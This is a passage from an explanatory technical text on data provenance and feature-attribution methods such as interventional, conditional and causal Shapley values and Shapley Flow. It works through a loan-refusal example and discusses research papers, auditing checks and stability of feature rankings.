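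These formulas show whether a row exists. They don't give the new median income after someone deletes a past applicant, because calculating it requires the actual incomes. Researchers have extended the idea to sums and other totals, but Glavic and colleagues warn that even the ordinary formulas often become too long for a person to interpret.

### How much detail to keep

A provenance record can describe whole tables, columns, rows or single cells. The choice decides whether the applicant's problem appears in it at all.

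| Level | What the record contains in the loan case | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The pipeline read the applications file and wrote a prepared version | What changed |
| Column | The fill-in step changed the income column | Whose income was blank |
| Row | The fill-in step processed this application | Which value in it changed |
| Cell | This applicant's income was blank and became 3.0 | Whether 3.0 was right |

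Chapman and colleagues compared their cell-level record with one made by adding a few logging calls to a script. They drew up 12 questions that a data scientist might ask about a pipeline. A data scientist could answer four of them from the logging calls, such as which operations the pipeline applied to a column, and all 12 from the cell-level record, including which inputs influenced a given value. The researchers chose the questions themselves, and several are about single values or rows, which favours their method. But the applicant's question is also about a single value or row.

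Recording every cell takes time and space. Chapman, Lauro and colleagues rebuilt the system and repeated the tests on the same three pipelines in *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023). The German Credit pipeline prepares data for predicting whether someone is a good loan candidate, and the Census pipeline for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

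| Pipeline | Input rows | Storage, 2021 system | Storage, 2023 system | Capture time, 2023 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 75 MB | 20 MB | 1.8 s |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 199 MB | 71 MB | 1.4 s |
| Census | 32,561 | 3.8 GB | 1.04 GB | 28 s |

The Census pipeline took about 8 seconds without recording. In the 2021 system, recording added 386 seconds to a single step, one-hot encoding, which replaces a column of categories with a separate column of 0s and 1s for each category. This step created 90 new columns for 32,561 people, or about 2.9 million new cells, and the system had to record each cell separately.

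The 2023 paper reports that capture became about ten times faster, mainly because of a more compact format and a different database. The team had also moved from a 32-processor server to a laptop, so the times are not a controlled comparison. Storage use fell by roughly two thirds to three quarters, and the change of machine doesn't affect that comparison.

Both systems record only what a step changes, so the size of the record depends heavily on the step. In the 2023 system, filling the gaps in one column of a 5.2 GB table with 390,978 rows produced 15 MB of provenance. Joining a 349 MB table to a 117 MB table produced 1.02 GB, more than twice their combined size.

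For the lender, a cell-level record of each new application should add little overhead, since an application has only a few cells. Most of the overhead would come from the training data. A reasonable compromise might be to record most of the training data's preparation by column and keep cell-level entries for imputed values and deleted rows.

### Capturing the record from ordinary scripts

The 2021 system required analysts to add a recording call wherever they wanted provenance. The 2023 system mostly avoids this for scripts written with Pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The analyst adds a few lines that wrap the tables in a tracker, which compares each table before and after every operation. It records new features if columns have appeared, and an imputation if there are fewer blanks.

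This works even without access to an operation's code, but the tracker's record of where the new values came from is a guess. For an imputation, it treats each value in the column as derived from all the values that column held before. That is roughly right for a median calculated from the table itself. But some imputation methods estimate a missing value from several other columns, and Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that their tracker misses those links.

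This rule would also cause a problem in the loan case, because the applicant's blank field is in a new application and the median comes from the training data. A tracker that covered only the table of new applications would attribute the 3.0 to that table's income column. If the table contained just this one application, the record would show the 3.0 deriving only from a blank. The lender would have to log the training median separately.

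Chapman and colleagues describe a tool named mlinspect, which intercepts calls to data-preparation functions while a script runs and builds a graph of the operations. The user chooses inspections in advance, such as measuring the share of a protected group in the data, and mlinspect runs them after each operation. It can also follow individual rows by attaching identifiers to them. Schelter, Guha and Grafberger (2024), in *Automated Provenance-Based Screening of ML Data Preparation Pipelines*, explain why automatic checks are needed. Real pipelines combine, filter and encode several raw sources, which makes them tedious to check by hand, whereas academic benchmarks typically start from prepared data.

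Suppose the lender deleted training applications with blank incomes, and self-employed people left the field blank more often than others. Comparing each group's share of the data before and after that step would show that the proportion of self-employed applicants fell. If the lender filled in the blanks instead, every row would remain and the shares would stay the same, so the comparison would show no change. Finding the wrong income of 3.0 requires a record for that individual cell.

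Schelter and Grafberger (2024) argue that techniques such as provenance tracking are rarely adopted because they need clean code that states what each step should do, while data scientists typically write messy scripts. They propose using large language models to rewrite the scripts.

*From XAI to XEE* (Missier, Torlone and colleagues, 2025) describes PROLIT, a tool that records how a Pandas script changes data. A language model first identifies the separate operations in the script, documents them and rewrites the script in a standard format. PROLIT then runs the rewritten script and records which data each operation used and produced in a graph database, which stores items and the links between them. When a user asks a question, a language model turns it into a database query and briefly explains the result in plain language. To save space, PROLIT can keep only a few example rows for each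 operation, or show only the operations and the columns they affected.

Gregori, Lazzaro and colleagues (2025) present the same approach in *An LLM-guided platform for multi-granular collection and management of data provenance*. They first studied publicly available pipelines to find out which features such a tool most needed.

The rewriting could introduce an error that is hard to notice. If the lender's original script deletes duplicate applications before calculating the median, and the language model swaps the two steps, the median might change. PROLIT would then accurately record a program that the lender never used. Even if the rewritten code is correct, the description beside it could be wrong, for example by calling the median a mean. The queries and the plain-language answers could contain mistakes too. Missier and colleagues don't report how often any of this happens.

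Running both scripts on the same data and comparing the resulting tables cell by cell would catch many rewriting errors, but not wrong descriptions. Lenders in the EU have a particular reason to make this comparison, because the Court of Justice requires them to explain the procedure they actually applied.

Missier and colleagues illustrate PROLIT with a passenger from the Titanic dataset. Her age is missing, so one step fills in the median, and a later step encodes her sex as two columns of 0s and 1s. Their diagram gives the filled-in age as 5, but the median age in the usual version of the dataset is 28, so the 5 is probably a mistake. A cell-level record makes such a mistake easy to find, because anyone with the data can recalculate the median.

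### Before the pipeline starts

All of these tools start recording when a script loads its data. Someone else may have collected, copied or edited the data long before that, and other kinds of documentation have to cover that earlier history.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, first appeared in 2018 and proposed that every dataset come with a document like the ones that accompany electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. They are also asked whether any information is missing from individual records and how they processed missing values, so a carefully written datasheet for the lender's past applications would include the median rule. It would not cover our applicant, who wasn't in that dataset. Its accuracy would depend on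 what the creators knew and chose to disclose.

Outside audits can check claims about where data came from. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), by Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues, traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that on popular sites that host datasets, licence information was missing more than 70% of the time and error rates were above 50%. Permissions also change, so a record of them needs a date. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), from the same initiative, reported that within about a year, websites had fully restricted the use of roughly 5% of the text in C4, a large collection of web pages that many developers train models on.

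These audits mainly examine who made the data and who may use it, and a properly licensed dataset can still contain many incorrect incomes.

The EU requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers list the main public datasets they used and describe data from other sources, including licensed collections, their users, web crawling and other AI models. For crawled data, they name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can name fewer. They also describe how they respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content.

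The summary leaves out individual works and most of the domains, and it requires little detail about other cleaning steps. A newspaper might learn from it that a developer had used its website, but not which articles the developer used or what it did to them before training. The duty doesn't apply to a small scoring formula like the lender's, so our applicant would get nothing from it.

### Checking that the records exist

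Software engineers normally test a system against written requirements, but "the model must be interpretable" is hard to test. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, April 2026) replaces it with a list of records that the development process must save, each of which an engineer can check. For data, the paper's wider catalogue of useful records includes the source, the collection method, and the person and date for every preprocessing step.

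They tried this on two small examples. The first was a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The requirements were to save the training and test data, the preprocessing steps and the final formula. They then followed the saved steps in Excel, where they removed empty data points, standardised the input and fitted the line. This gave the same formula as the original code.

The second was a model that predicted whether a person had a high income. Its calculations were too complex to reproduce by hand. The team also saved the selected features and a set of counterfactual explanations. They used these to map the combinations of age, education and weekly working hours for which the model predicted a high income.

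The first test is convincing because rebuilding the formula in a different program shows that the saved steps were sufficient. The second is weaker because it has no comparable check that the map was right or that it helped anyone understand the model better. The team also found that common tracking tools couldn't properly store preprocessing steps. Even yProv4ML, the PROV-based library they chose instead, had no correct place for these steps, so the team had to record them as model parameters.

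The loan system could pass a test like this and still leave the applicant without an answer. The lender could satisfy every requirement from the first experiment by saving its training data, the median rule and the score formula, but none of those records would show that this applicant's field was blank. A useful extra requirement would be to mark every imputed value in every application the system scores.

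### Derivation without dependence

A complete and accurate record doesn't show that changing a source would have changed the output. Customer 17's entry in the list of applicants with debts derives from three rows: the car loan, the credit card and the application. Removing either the car loan or the credit card alone makes no difference, because the other is enough to keep the entry there. Only the application is a but-for cause, meaning that the entry would disappear if that row alone were removed.

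Glavic and colleagues describe a measure of this difference called responsibility. A source row's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other rows that must be deleted before the row becomes a but-for cause. The application needs no other deletions, so k is 0 and it scores 1. The car loan becomes a but-for cause only after the credit card is deleted, so k is 1 and it scores 1/2. A plain list of sources gives no basis for ranking the application above the car loan.

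Responsibility measures the effect of removing rows, but many questions are about the effect of changing values. The applicant's income of 3.0 is the median of the past incomes in the training data, so it derives from all of them. Yet if the highest of those incomes had been 15 thousand instead of 12 thousand, the median would still be 3.0. Even a change that alters the median may not alter the decision. With a median of 3.2, the applicant's score would have been 23.75, which is still a refusal.

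A cause can also be missing from the record because it was never data. The lender designed an application form that people could submit without stating an income. If the form had required one, the program would presumably have received 4.0 and accepted the application. Tracing back from the ratio would not reach that design choice unless somebody had recorded it in the history.

To find out whether a source mattered, someone has to change it and rerun the later steps. The lender can do that for the blank income field only if it has saved the division, score formula and cutoff it used on the day of the refusal.

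## Measuring which inputs changed the model's output

Anyone who can run the loan program can change one of its inputs and see how the score changes. This tests a claim about the program, not about the world. The earlier calculation compared our applicant with one reference applicant, so each input had only two possible values. But people often want to know why a score differs from the average for a whole population. When the analyst leaves out an input in that comparison, no single reference value can replace it, so the analyst has to average over many values. There are two main ways to do this, and they can give different answers about how much the same input contributed to the score.

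### Two ways to leave an input out

Let f be the program, x the case to explain and X a randomly chosen past case. For any group T of inputs that keep the values of the case, interventional attribution uses the average output

$$v_{\text{int}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

and conditional attribution uses

$$v_{\text{cond}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_T = x_T\bigr]$$

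Suppose T contains only our applicant's 1 year in the job. To get the interventional value, we set the years to 1, take a random past applicant's payment ratio, compute the model's score, and average over many such draws. To get the conditional value, we do the same but take ratios only from past applicants who had also been in their jobs for 1 year. In both cases, the Shapley formula turns these averages into a score for each input.

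Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a program that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and both are 1 in half the cases, so the average output is ½.

Suppose we add x₂ first. Under intervention, fixing x₂ has no effect on x₁, so the average output stays at ½ and x₂ contributes nothing. Under conditioning, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so the expected output moves from ½ to x₁. If we add x₂ second, it changes nothing under either method, because x₁ has already settled the output. The conditional score of the unused copy is therefore

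$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

and its interventional score is 0. When both inputs are 1, conditional attribution gives the copy ¼, exactly as much as the input the program returns.

This seems to break the guarantee that an input which never contributes gets a Shapley value of zero. Janzing and his co-authors explain that the guarantee applies to v, not f. Under conditioning, adding x₂ to the group changes v, even though f never uses x₂.

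One argument for intervention is that measuring an input's effect means setting that input, which leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution, including any correlations among themselves. The interventional value is the expected output after do(X_T = x_T).

Most people encounter these scores through SHAP, a software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Their paper defined the scores using conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so the software approximated them by treating the inputs as independent, which gives the interventional value. Janzing and his co-authors concluded that the interventional value is the right one to use and that the original definition was mistaken. They wrote their paper partly to stop other researchers from modifying the software to match that definition more closely.

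The name SHAP covers more than one calculation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, is interventional by default. TreeSHAP, which handles models made of decision trees, has an interventional mode and a mode that estimates conditional averages from how the training data split along the trees. The two modes give different results when features are correlated.

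Each possible group of inputs needs its own average. Two inputs form 4 groups, but 20 inputs form more than a million. To handle this, KernelSHAP samples some of the groups, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

### Scoring the loan inputs both ways

Suppose that past applicants have an average payment ratio of 30 and have spent 6 years in their jobs on average. Suppose also that each extra year in the job goes with a ratio 1 point lower, so the expected ratio is 30 − (years − 6). For someone with 1 year in the job, that is 35. The score formula, 5 + 0.5R, then gives these averages:

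| Inputs that keep the applicant's values | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Years in the job only | 20 | 22.5 |
| Payment ratio only | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 25 |

Only the second row differs. Under intervention, the years get 0 and the ratio gets 5, as they did in the comparison with the reference applicant. Under conditioning, the years get ½(22.5 − 20) + ½(25 − 25) = 1.25 and the ratio gets ½(25 − 20) + ½(25 − 22.5) = 3.75. Each pair adds up to the 5-point difference between the applicant's score and the average.

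The 1.25 is the average of 2.5 and 0. Learning of the applicant's short time in the job would raise someone's estimate of the score by 2.5 points if they knew nothing else about the applicant, but would not change it if they already knew the ratio.

The choice between conditional and interventional scores could affect the reasons the lender gives the applicant. Regulation B, the American rule on credit refusals, requires those reasons to match the factors the lender actually scored. A lender that used the conditional scores might list "short time in present job" second, although the formula gives time in the job no weight. A lender that used the interventional scores would not make this mistake.

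### The case for conditioning

A drawback of intervention is that it runs the program on combinations of inputs that may never occur. In the loan case, it pairs our applicant's ratio of 40 with the job histories of people who have held the same job for decades. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland objected to this in 2019. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts that they were concerned with risk management and argued that such combinations produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. Christopher Frye and colleagues later proposed filling in the absent inputs only with values that could realistically occur alongside the present ones.

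Four small programs show why this objection is serious. As in the earlier example, the two inputs are always equal, so the combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur. All four programs return 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so nobody could tell them apart by observing their outputs on real cases. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ when both inputs are 1.

| Program | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
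|---|---|---|
| Returns x₁ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| Returns x₂ | 0 and ½ | ¼ and ¼ |
| Returns x₁ × x₂ | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| Returns x₁, except 100 for (1, 0) and −100 for (0, 1) | 50.25 and −49.75 | ¼ and ¼ |

The interventional scores in the last row make no sense as an explanation of an output of 1, because they come almost entirely from inputs that nobody will ever submit. A flexible model could easily end up with strange outputs on such inputs, since the training data contain nothing to correct them. The conditional scores avoid this problem, but they are the same for a program that returns x₁ and one that returns x₂, so an auditor can't use them to find out whether a program uses x₂.

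Conditioning is also harder to do. We assumed a simple formula for the expected ratio, but a real lender would have to estimate it. With dozens of inputs, few or no past applicants would match a given set of values, so the lender would need a statistical model of how the inputs vary together. Any errors in that model would affect the scores.

Janzing and colleagues compared interventional and conditional scores on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data, with 1,000 runs in each setting. They defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, and interventional scores had smaller errors. But for a linear model, interventional attribution calculates exactly that quantity, so the experiment couldn't have favoured conditioning and doesn't settle the dispute.

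Intervention is the better choice for our applicant, who wants to know what the program did. The lender knows its score formula for every combination of inputs, including those that never occur, so unrealistic combinations are not a problem here. With a more flexible model, the analyst should check how much the attribution scores depend on such combinations. Neither method accounts for one feature causing another in the world, which a third kind of score, causal attribution, is designed to do.

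### What a score of zero means

According to the survey, interventional scores measure how the output changes when someone forces an input to take another value, while conditional scores measure how the expected output changes when someone learns an input's value. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) extends this idea beyond Shapley values by defining several ways in which a feature can have no importance. Whether the years in the job count as irrelevant depends on which definition is used.

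| Kind of irrelevance | What it means in the loan case | Are the years irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The formula gives the same score whatever the years | Yes |
| Marginal statistical | Knowing the years tells us nothing about the score | No, the expected score falls by 0.5 for each year |
| Conditional statistical | Once we know the ratio, the years tell us nothing more about the score | Yes |
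| Risk-based | The best model without the years predicts repayment as well as the best model with them | Unknown without training and comparing models |
| Causal | Changing a person's years in the job would not affect repayment | Unknown without evidence about the world |

Conditional attribution can give a nonzero score to an input that is conditionally irrelevant. The years add no information once we know the ratio, but they get 1.25 points because the method also counts the order in which we learn the years before the ratio. A nonzero score also doesn't establish that an input is linked to repayment, since a model can use an input only to cancel noise in another one. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

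The distinction also matters for discrimination, because an interventional score of zero for a protected characteristic doesn't show that a lender meets demographic parity. This common fairness criterion requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the characteristic, and Raskutti and colleagues classify it as a demand for marginal irrelevance. Suppose the second input were a protected characteristic instead of the years in the job. The formula would give it no weight, so its interventional score would be zero, but one group could still receive higher risk scores on average because its members had higher payment ratios.

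They also advise against swapping methods within an analysis, or testing them against each other, unless the methods target the same kind of irrelevance. The survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be error, but we should expect some of it when methods target different kinds of irrelevance.

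*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind attribution scores. For Shapley values, the most important assumptions are how the method treats absent inputs and what it compares the case with. A usable entry for the loan case would be: "These are interventional Shapley values for the risk score, in points, compared with the average past applicant. Payment ratio has a value of +5, and years in the job has a value of 0." Without the first sentence, a reader couldn't tell why another analyst had obtained +3.75 and +1.25.

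### A badly chosen reference

The survey uses the program f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show that the correct attribution depends on the reference. Compared with (0, 0), each input gets ½, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Compared with (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1.

A reference is a poor choice when it doesn't fit the question. Many programs for explaining neural networks use zero for every input as the reference. In the loan case, that would be someone with no debt payments who started a job today. Their score would be 5, and the ratio would get 20 points. This correctly explains why our applicant scored higher than a person with no debts, but that wasn't the question. Comparing the applicant with someone exactly at the cutoff of 22 would give the ratio 3 points, which is how far the score has to fall for an acceptance.

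Changing the reference can change the signs of the scores as well as their size. The survey cites work on Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity along a path from the reference to the input. For the same model and input, most features' scores could have opposite signs depending on whether the reference was zeros or averages.

An input can also disappear from the explanation, because it gets a score of zero whenever it equals its reference value. If the lender's model had used income as a separate input, a reference income of 3.0 would have given the applicant's filled-in income a score of zero. That income was the only wrong number, but it would have stood out least because the fill-in rule used the most typical value available.

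The easiest way to catch a bad reference is to state which difference the scores add up to. For our applicant, the interventional scores add up to 5, the difference between 25 for this applicant and 20 for the average past applicant. If the reader asked about a different comparison, the reference is wrong. Recomputing the scores with a second defensible reference also shows how much of the ranking depends on the choice of reference.

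### Rankings that change with retraining

Suppose the lender retrains its model on a slightly different sample of past applicants and gets a new formula, 23 − 0.5 × years. The new formula gives the same score as the old one for anyone whose ratio is exactly 36 minus their years in the job. If most applicants' ratios are close to that value, the two formulas will be about equally accurate.

Under the new formula, our applicant scores 22.5, so the lender refuses the loan again. But the years account for all 2.5 points above the average and the ratio for none. The blank income field is also no longer a but-for cause of the refusal, because an income of 4.0 would leave the score at 22.5.

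Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can fully avoid this problem. They consider three properties of a ranking. A faithful ranking matches the importance scores of the model it describes. A stable ranking is the same for every retrained model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The two loan formulas show the conflict. The ratio ranks first in one formula, and the years rank first in the other. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both formulas, so a ranking that is both complete and stable will be unfaithful to one of them.

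The proof's one assumption is that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce models that rank them in either order. The paper calls this the Rashomon property and argues that it holds when the features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure is partly random and has no built-in preference between them. Correlation alone isn't enough, although the paper's subtitle suggests it is. The team verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, but Lean can't check whether the assumption holds for a particular lender's data.

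Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset and ranked the features by their average SHAP scores. The order of two tumour size measurements, which had a correlation of 0.98, had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% would be a coin toss. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its flip rate was 2%. In a set of 32,581 real loans, the team found three correlated pairs and no unstable rankings.

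The paper also reports a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 models trained on each. It found unstable rankings in 52 datasets, or 68%. A dataset counted as unstable if even one pair of correlated features changed order in more than 10% of the models. This criterion is easy to meet in a dataset with hundreds of pairs, and the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more. The paper suggests that the true figure is higher because the survey would have missed some cases, but it gives the survey's power to detect them as 32% in one place and about 60% in another.

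In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated income features and 25 models, 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. The applications were artificial, so the percentage is weak evidence about real lenders, but it shows that the problem can affect individual explanations as well as overall rankings.

Conditional attribution doesn't remove the instability when two features are truly interchangeable, because the same symmetry argument applies to it. The paper's experiments on this point are weak. They compare modes of the SHAP software that the team acknowledges may not implement conditional attribution properly. Also, one table reports a flip rate of 48% and another reports 0% for what appears to be the same setting.

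The proposed remedy, DASH, averages the importance scores of many retrained models and reports a tie when features are too close to separate. On simulated data, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. For the two tumour measurements, the rate was still about 30% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50. The team had trained only 50 models, so the rate may have reached zero because there was only one possible average of 50.

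DASH is useful for a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general. But only one model refused our applicant's loan, and an average over 25 models that the lender never used could give a reason that played no part in the decision. The lender should explain the model it used, and tell its engineers and regulator if retrained models would have given other reasons.

To check how stable the feature ranking is, the lender can retrain the model at least five times with different random seeds and compare the scores. In the paper, the order of two features counts as unreliable if the average difference between their scores, divided by its standard error, is below 1.96. If the training procedure gives the same model every time when the data and settings are fixed, the lender would also need to vary the sample of past applicants, or the ranking will look more stable than it is.

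### Models built to hide an input

Misleading scores can arise by accident, but someone could also produce them on purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites research showing that manipulation can produce almost any pattern of scores while barely changing the predictions.

The four small programs show why this is possible. Interventional scores depend partly on the model's outputs for combinations of inputs that never occur, and a developer can change those outputs without changing the decision for any real applicant. So a lender could use a forbidden feature in its real decisions while the scores made something else appear responsible.

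Conditional scores depend much less on unrealistic combinations of feature values, but they don't reliably expose the trick. They assign credit to any feature correlated with the ones the program uses, so a nonzero score for the forbidden feature wouldn't prove that the program used it.

A model that behaves differently on artificial inputs than on real applications is a warning sign. An auditor can check for this by comparing real applicants who differ only in the suspect feature and seeing whether the differences in their outcomes match the scores. A large change in the scores when the auditor replaces unrealistic combinations of features with realistic ones is also suspicious, although correlated features can cause the same change in a model that wasn't built to mislead auditors.

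These tests work best when the auditor is sure they are testing the program that makes the decisions. If the lender provides only a copy or a remote connection, the auditor should also rerun a sample of past applications and compare the results with the decisions on file. An auditor with access to the code could just read a formula as short as 5 + 0.5R.

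## Taking account of causes among the inputs

Interventional attribution gives years in the job an attribution of zero because the loan formula doesn't use them. But a short time in a job might keep a person's income down, which would raise the payment ratio and therefore the risk score. Years in the job would then affect the risk score indirectly. Interventional attribution misses this effect because it draws payment ratios from all past applicants, regardless of years in the job.

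Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, show the problem with an example adapted from Judea Pearl. A program takes the season, the rain, the sprinkler and the wetness of a pavement as inputs and predicts whether the pavement is slippery, but its formula uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Interventional attribution therefore gives the season zero. A reader might conclude that the season makes no difference, although it affects how often the sprinkler runs and how wet the pavement gets.

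### Letting the effects follow

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula but change the averages that go into it. For any group S of features, they use

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Janzing and colleagues also justified their scores with the do-operator, but they applied it to the values entered into the program, where changing one value doesn't change the others. Heskes and colleagues produced causal attributions by applying it to the features in the world, so that the absent features respond to the change.

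Suppose each extra year in a job causes the payment ratio to fall by 1 point on average. Setting the years to 1 then raises the expected score by 2.5 points, just as learning that they were 1 did under conditional attribution. The other averages match too, so the attributions are again 1.25 for the years and 3.75 for the ratio.

Here, though, the numbers depend on an assumption about causes. Suppose instead that the years and the ratio don't affect each other and a third factor, such as age, affects both. Setting the years would then not change the ratio, so the years would get 0 and the ratio 5. Conditional attribution would still give 1.25 and 3.75.

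The analyst must also choose which orders of the features to average over. The symmetric version uses all of them, while the asymmetric version uses only those in which causes come before their effects. If the years affect the ratio, the asymmetric version uses only the order with the years first, and each feature gets 2.5.

| Assumption about the world | Symmetric scores (years, ratio) | Asymmetric scores (years, ratio) |
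|---|---|---|
| The years affect the ratio | 1.25 and 3.75 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| The ratio affects the years | 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
| Each affects the other | 1.25 and 3.75 | 1.25 and 3.75 |

All four assumptions can produce the same data. The lender can't tell from its records of these two features which assumption is right, so the scores depend on the causal graph it chooses.

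Heskes and his co-authors also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. Let S be the features already set and i the one we add next. Then

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] - v(S)$$

$$\text{indirect} = v(S \cup \{i\}) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

The direct effect is the change in the average output when feature i takes its new value but the remaining features don't respond. The indirect effect is the further change when they do respond. In the first row of the table, the years have no direct effect because the formula doesn't use them. Their score is all indirect, since it comes entirely from the change in the ratio. The ratio's own score is all direct. Interventional scores contain only direct effects, so a cause that works entirely through another feature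 gets zero.

Even with the right graph, the score for the years can be wrong for a particular person. Suppose the years affect the ratio only through income. Our applicant left the income field blank, and the fill-in rule supplied 3.0, as it would have after 6 years in the job instead of 1. The years therefore had no effect for this applicant, although they do for people who state their income. Heskes and colleagues deliberately ignore the difference between a feature in the world and the value the program receives, and that difference caused this refusal.

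### Causes first, or every order

Ordinary Shapley values follow a symmetry rule, under which two features that always contribute equally must get equal scores. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, argue that this rule can hide what we know about causes. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information, but we might want to give all the credit to the cause. Their method drops the rule and lets the analyst choose how much weight to give each order in which features can be added. The scores still add up to the difference being explained.

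Putting causes first favours root causes, while putting effects first favours immediate causes and, in the loan case, gives the years 0 and the ratio 5. The analyst doesn't need a complete causal graph for either, because knowing that one feature precedes another is enough to rule out some orders. The remaining orders keep equal weight.

Frye and his co-authors tried the asymmetric, causes-first version on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small score under conditional attribution but the largest score of any feature under the asymmetric version, probably because sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses.

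These scores use conditional averages, so they show a causal effect only if no hidden factor affects both the early features and the later ones. That assumption may be reasonable for sex, but it is less reasonable for native country, since a family's circumstances can affect both where a child is born and how long the child stays in school. In the loan case, this method still gives the years a score of 1.25 even if the years and the ratio are correlated only because they share a cause. Heskes and colleagues avoid this mistake by asking the analyst to say whether a correlation comes from a hidden common cause.

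They also object to restricting the orders, using the example of XOR, a program that returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Each input is 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and the average output is ½. When the output is 1, the symmetric method gives each input ¼. Suppose the analyst then draws an arrow from the first input to the second and gives it a strength of zero. The data and the program haven't changed, but the asymmetric method must now add the first input first. Knowing only that input leaves the average output at ½, so the first input gets 0 and the second gets ½, while the symmetric scores stay at ¼ each.

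The jump occurs because the effect of one XOR input depends on the other. With the loan formula, an arrow of zero strength would change nothing, because each additional point on the ratio adds half a point to the score regardless of the years. The problem matters for more flexible models, where drawing an arrow for a link too weak to detect could change the ranking.

Heskes and colleagues compared the methods on a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They chose a day in October and one in December 2012, both at about 13°C, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional attribution gave nearly the same explanation for both days, attributing the predictions almost entirely to temperature, even though 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The asymmetric scores attributed the predictions mostly to the season, while the symmetric causal scores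 attributed them to both season and temperature.

The team finds the last explanation the most natural, but this is a judgement, because nobody knows the correct scores for those two days. They cite psychological theories that support different approaches. People may judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which favours using every order, or they may blame the root cause when events happen in sequence, which favours putting causes first. They recommend the asymmetric version only where there is a clear order in time, and call for user studies.

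Wang and colleagues criticize both versions. In their pavement example, the asymmetric method gives the season all the credit and the sprinkler none, even though switching the sprinkler by hand would change the prediction. Under the symmetric method, a feature loses credit just because one of its effects is also among the inputs. In the loan case, setting the years to 1 raises the expected score by 2.5 points, but the years get only 1.25 because the method splits the credit between the years and the ratio.

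### Giving credit to arrows

Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of the causal graph, each of which carries a value from a cause to its effect. The calculation starts with every arrow carrying the reference value, then switches the arrows one at a time to the values of the explained case. An arrow's credit is the change in output when it switches, averaged over the orders that the method allows.

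To use this in the loan case, we need to add a source for everything besides the years that affects the ratio. The years account for the ratio's rise from 30 to 35, and the other causes for its rise from 35 to 40.

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Years in the job → ratio | 2.5 |
| Other causes → ratio | 2.5 |
| Ratio → score | 5 |
| Years in the job → score | 0 |

An explanation boundary, as Wang and colleagues call it, is a line across the graph with the sources on one side and the score on the other. Everything on the score's side counts as the program. The points on the arrows that cross the line always add up to 5. If the line runs just before the formula, the ratio gets 5 points and the years get 0, as in interventional attribution. If it runs just after the sources, the years get 2.5 and the other causes get 2.5, which matches the asymmetric scores. The two methods disagree because they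 treat different parts of the graph as the program, and Shapley Flow shows both results at once.

The credits are easy to misread, though. Adding up the credits on the arrows that leave each feature gives 2.5 for the years and 5 for the ratio. The total is 7.5 for a difference of 5, because the 2.5 points from the years pass through both features and get counted twice.

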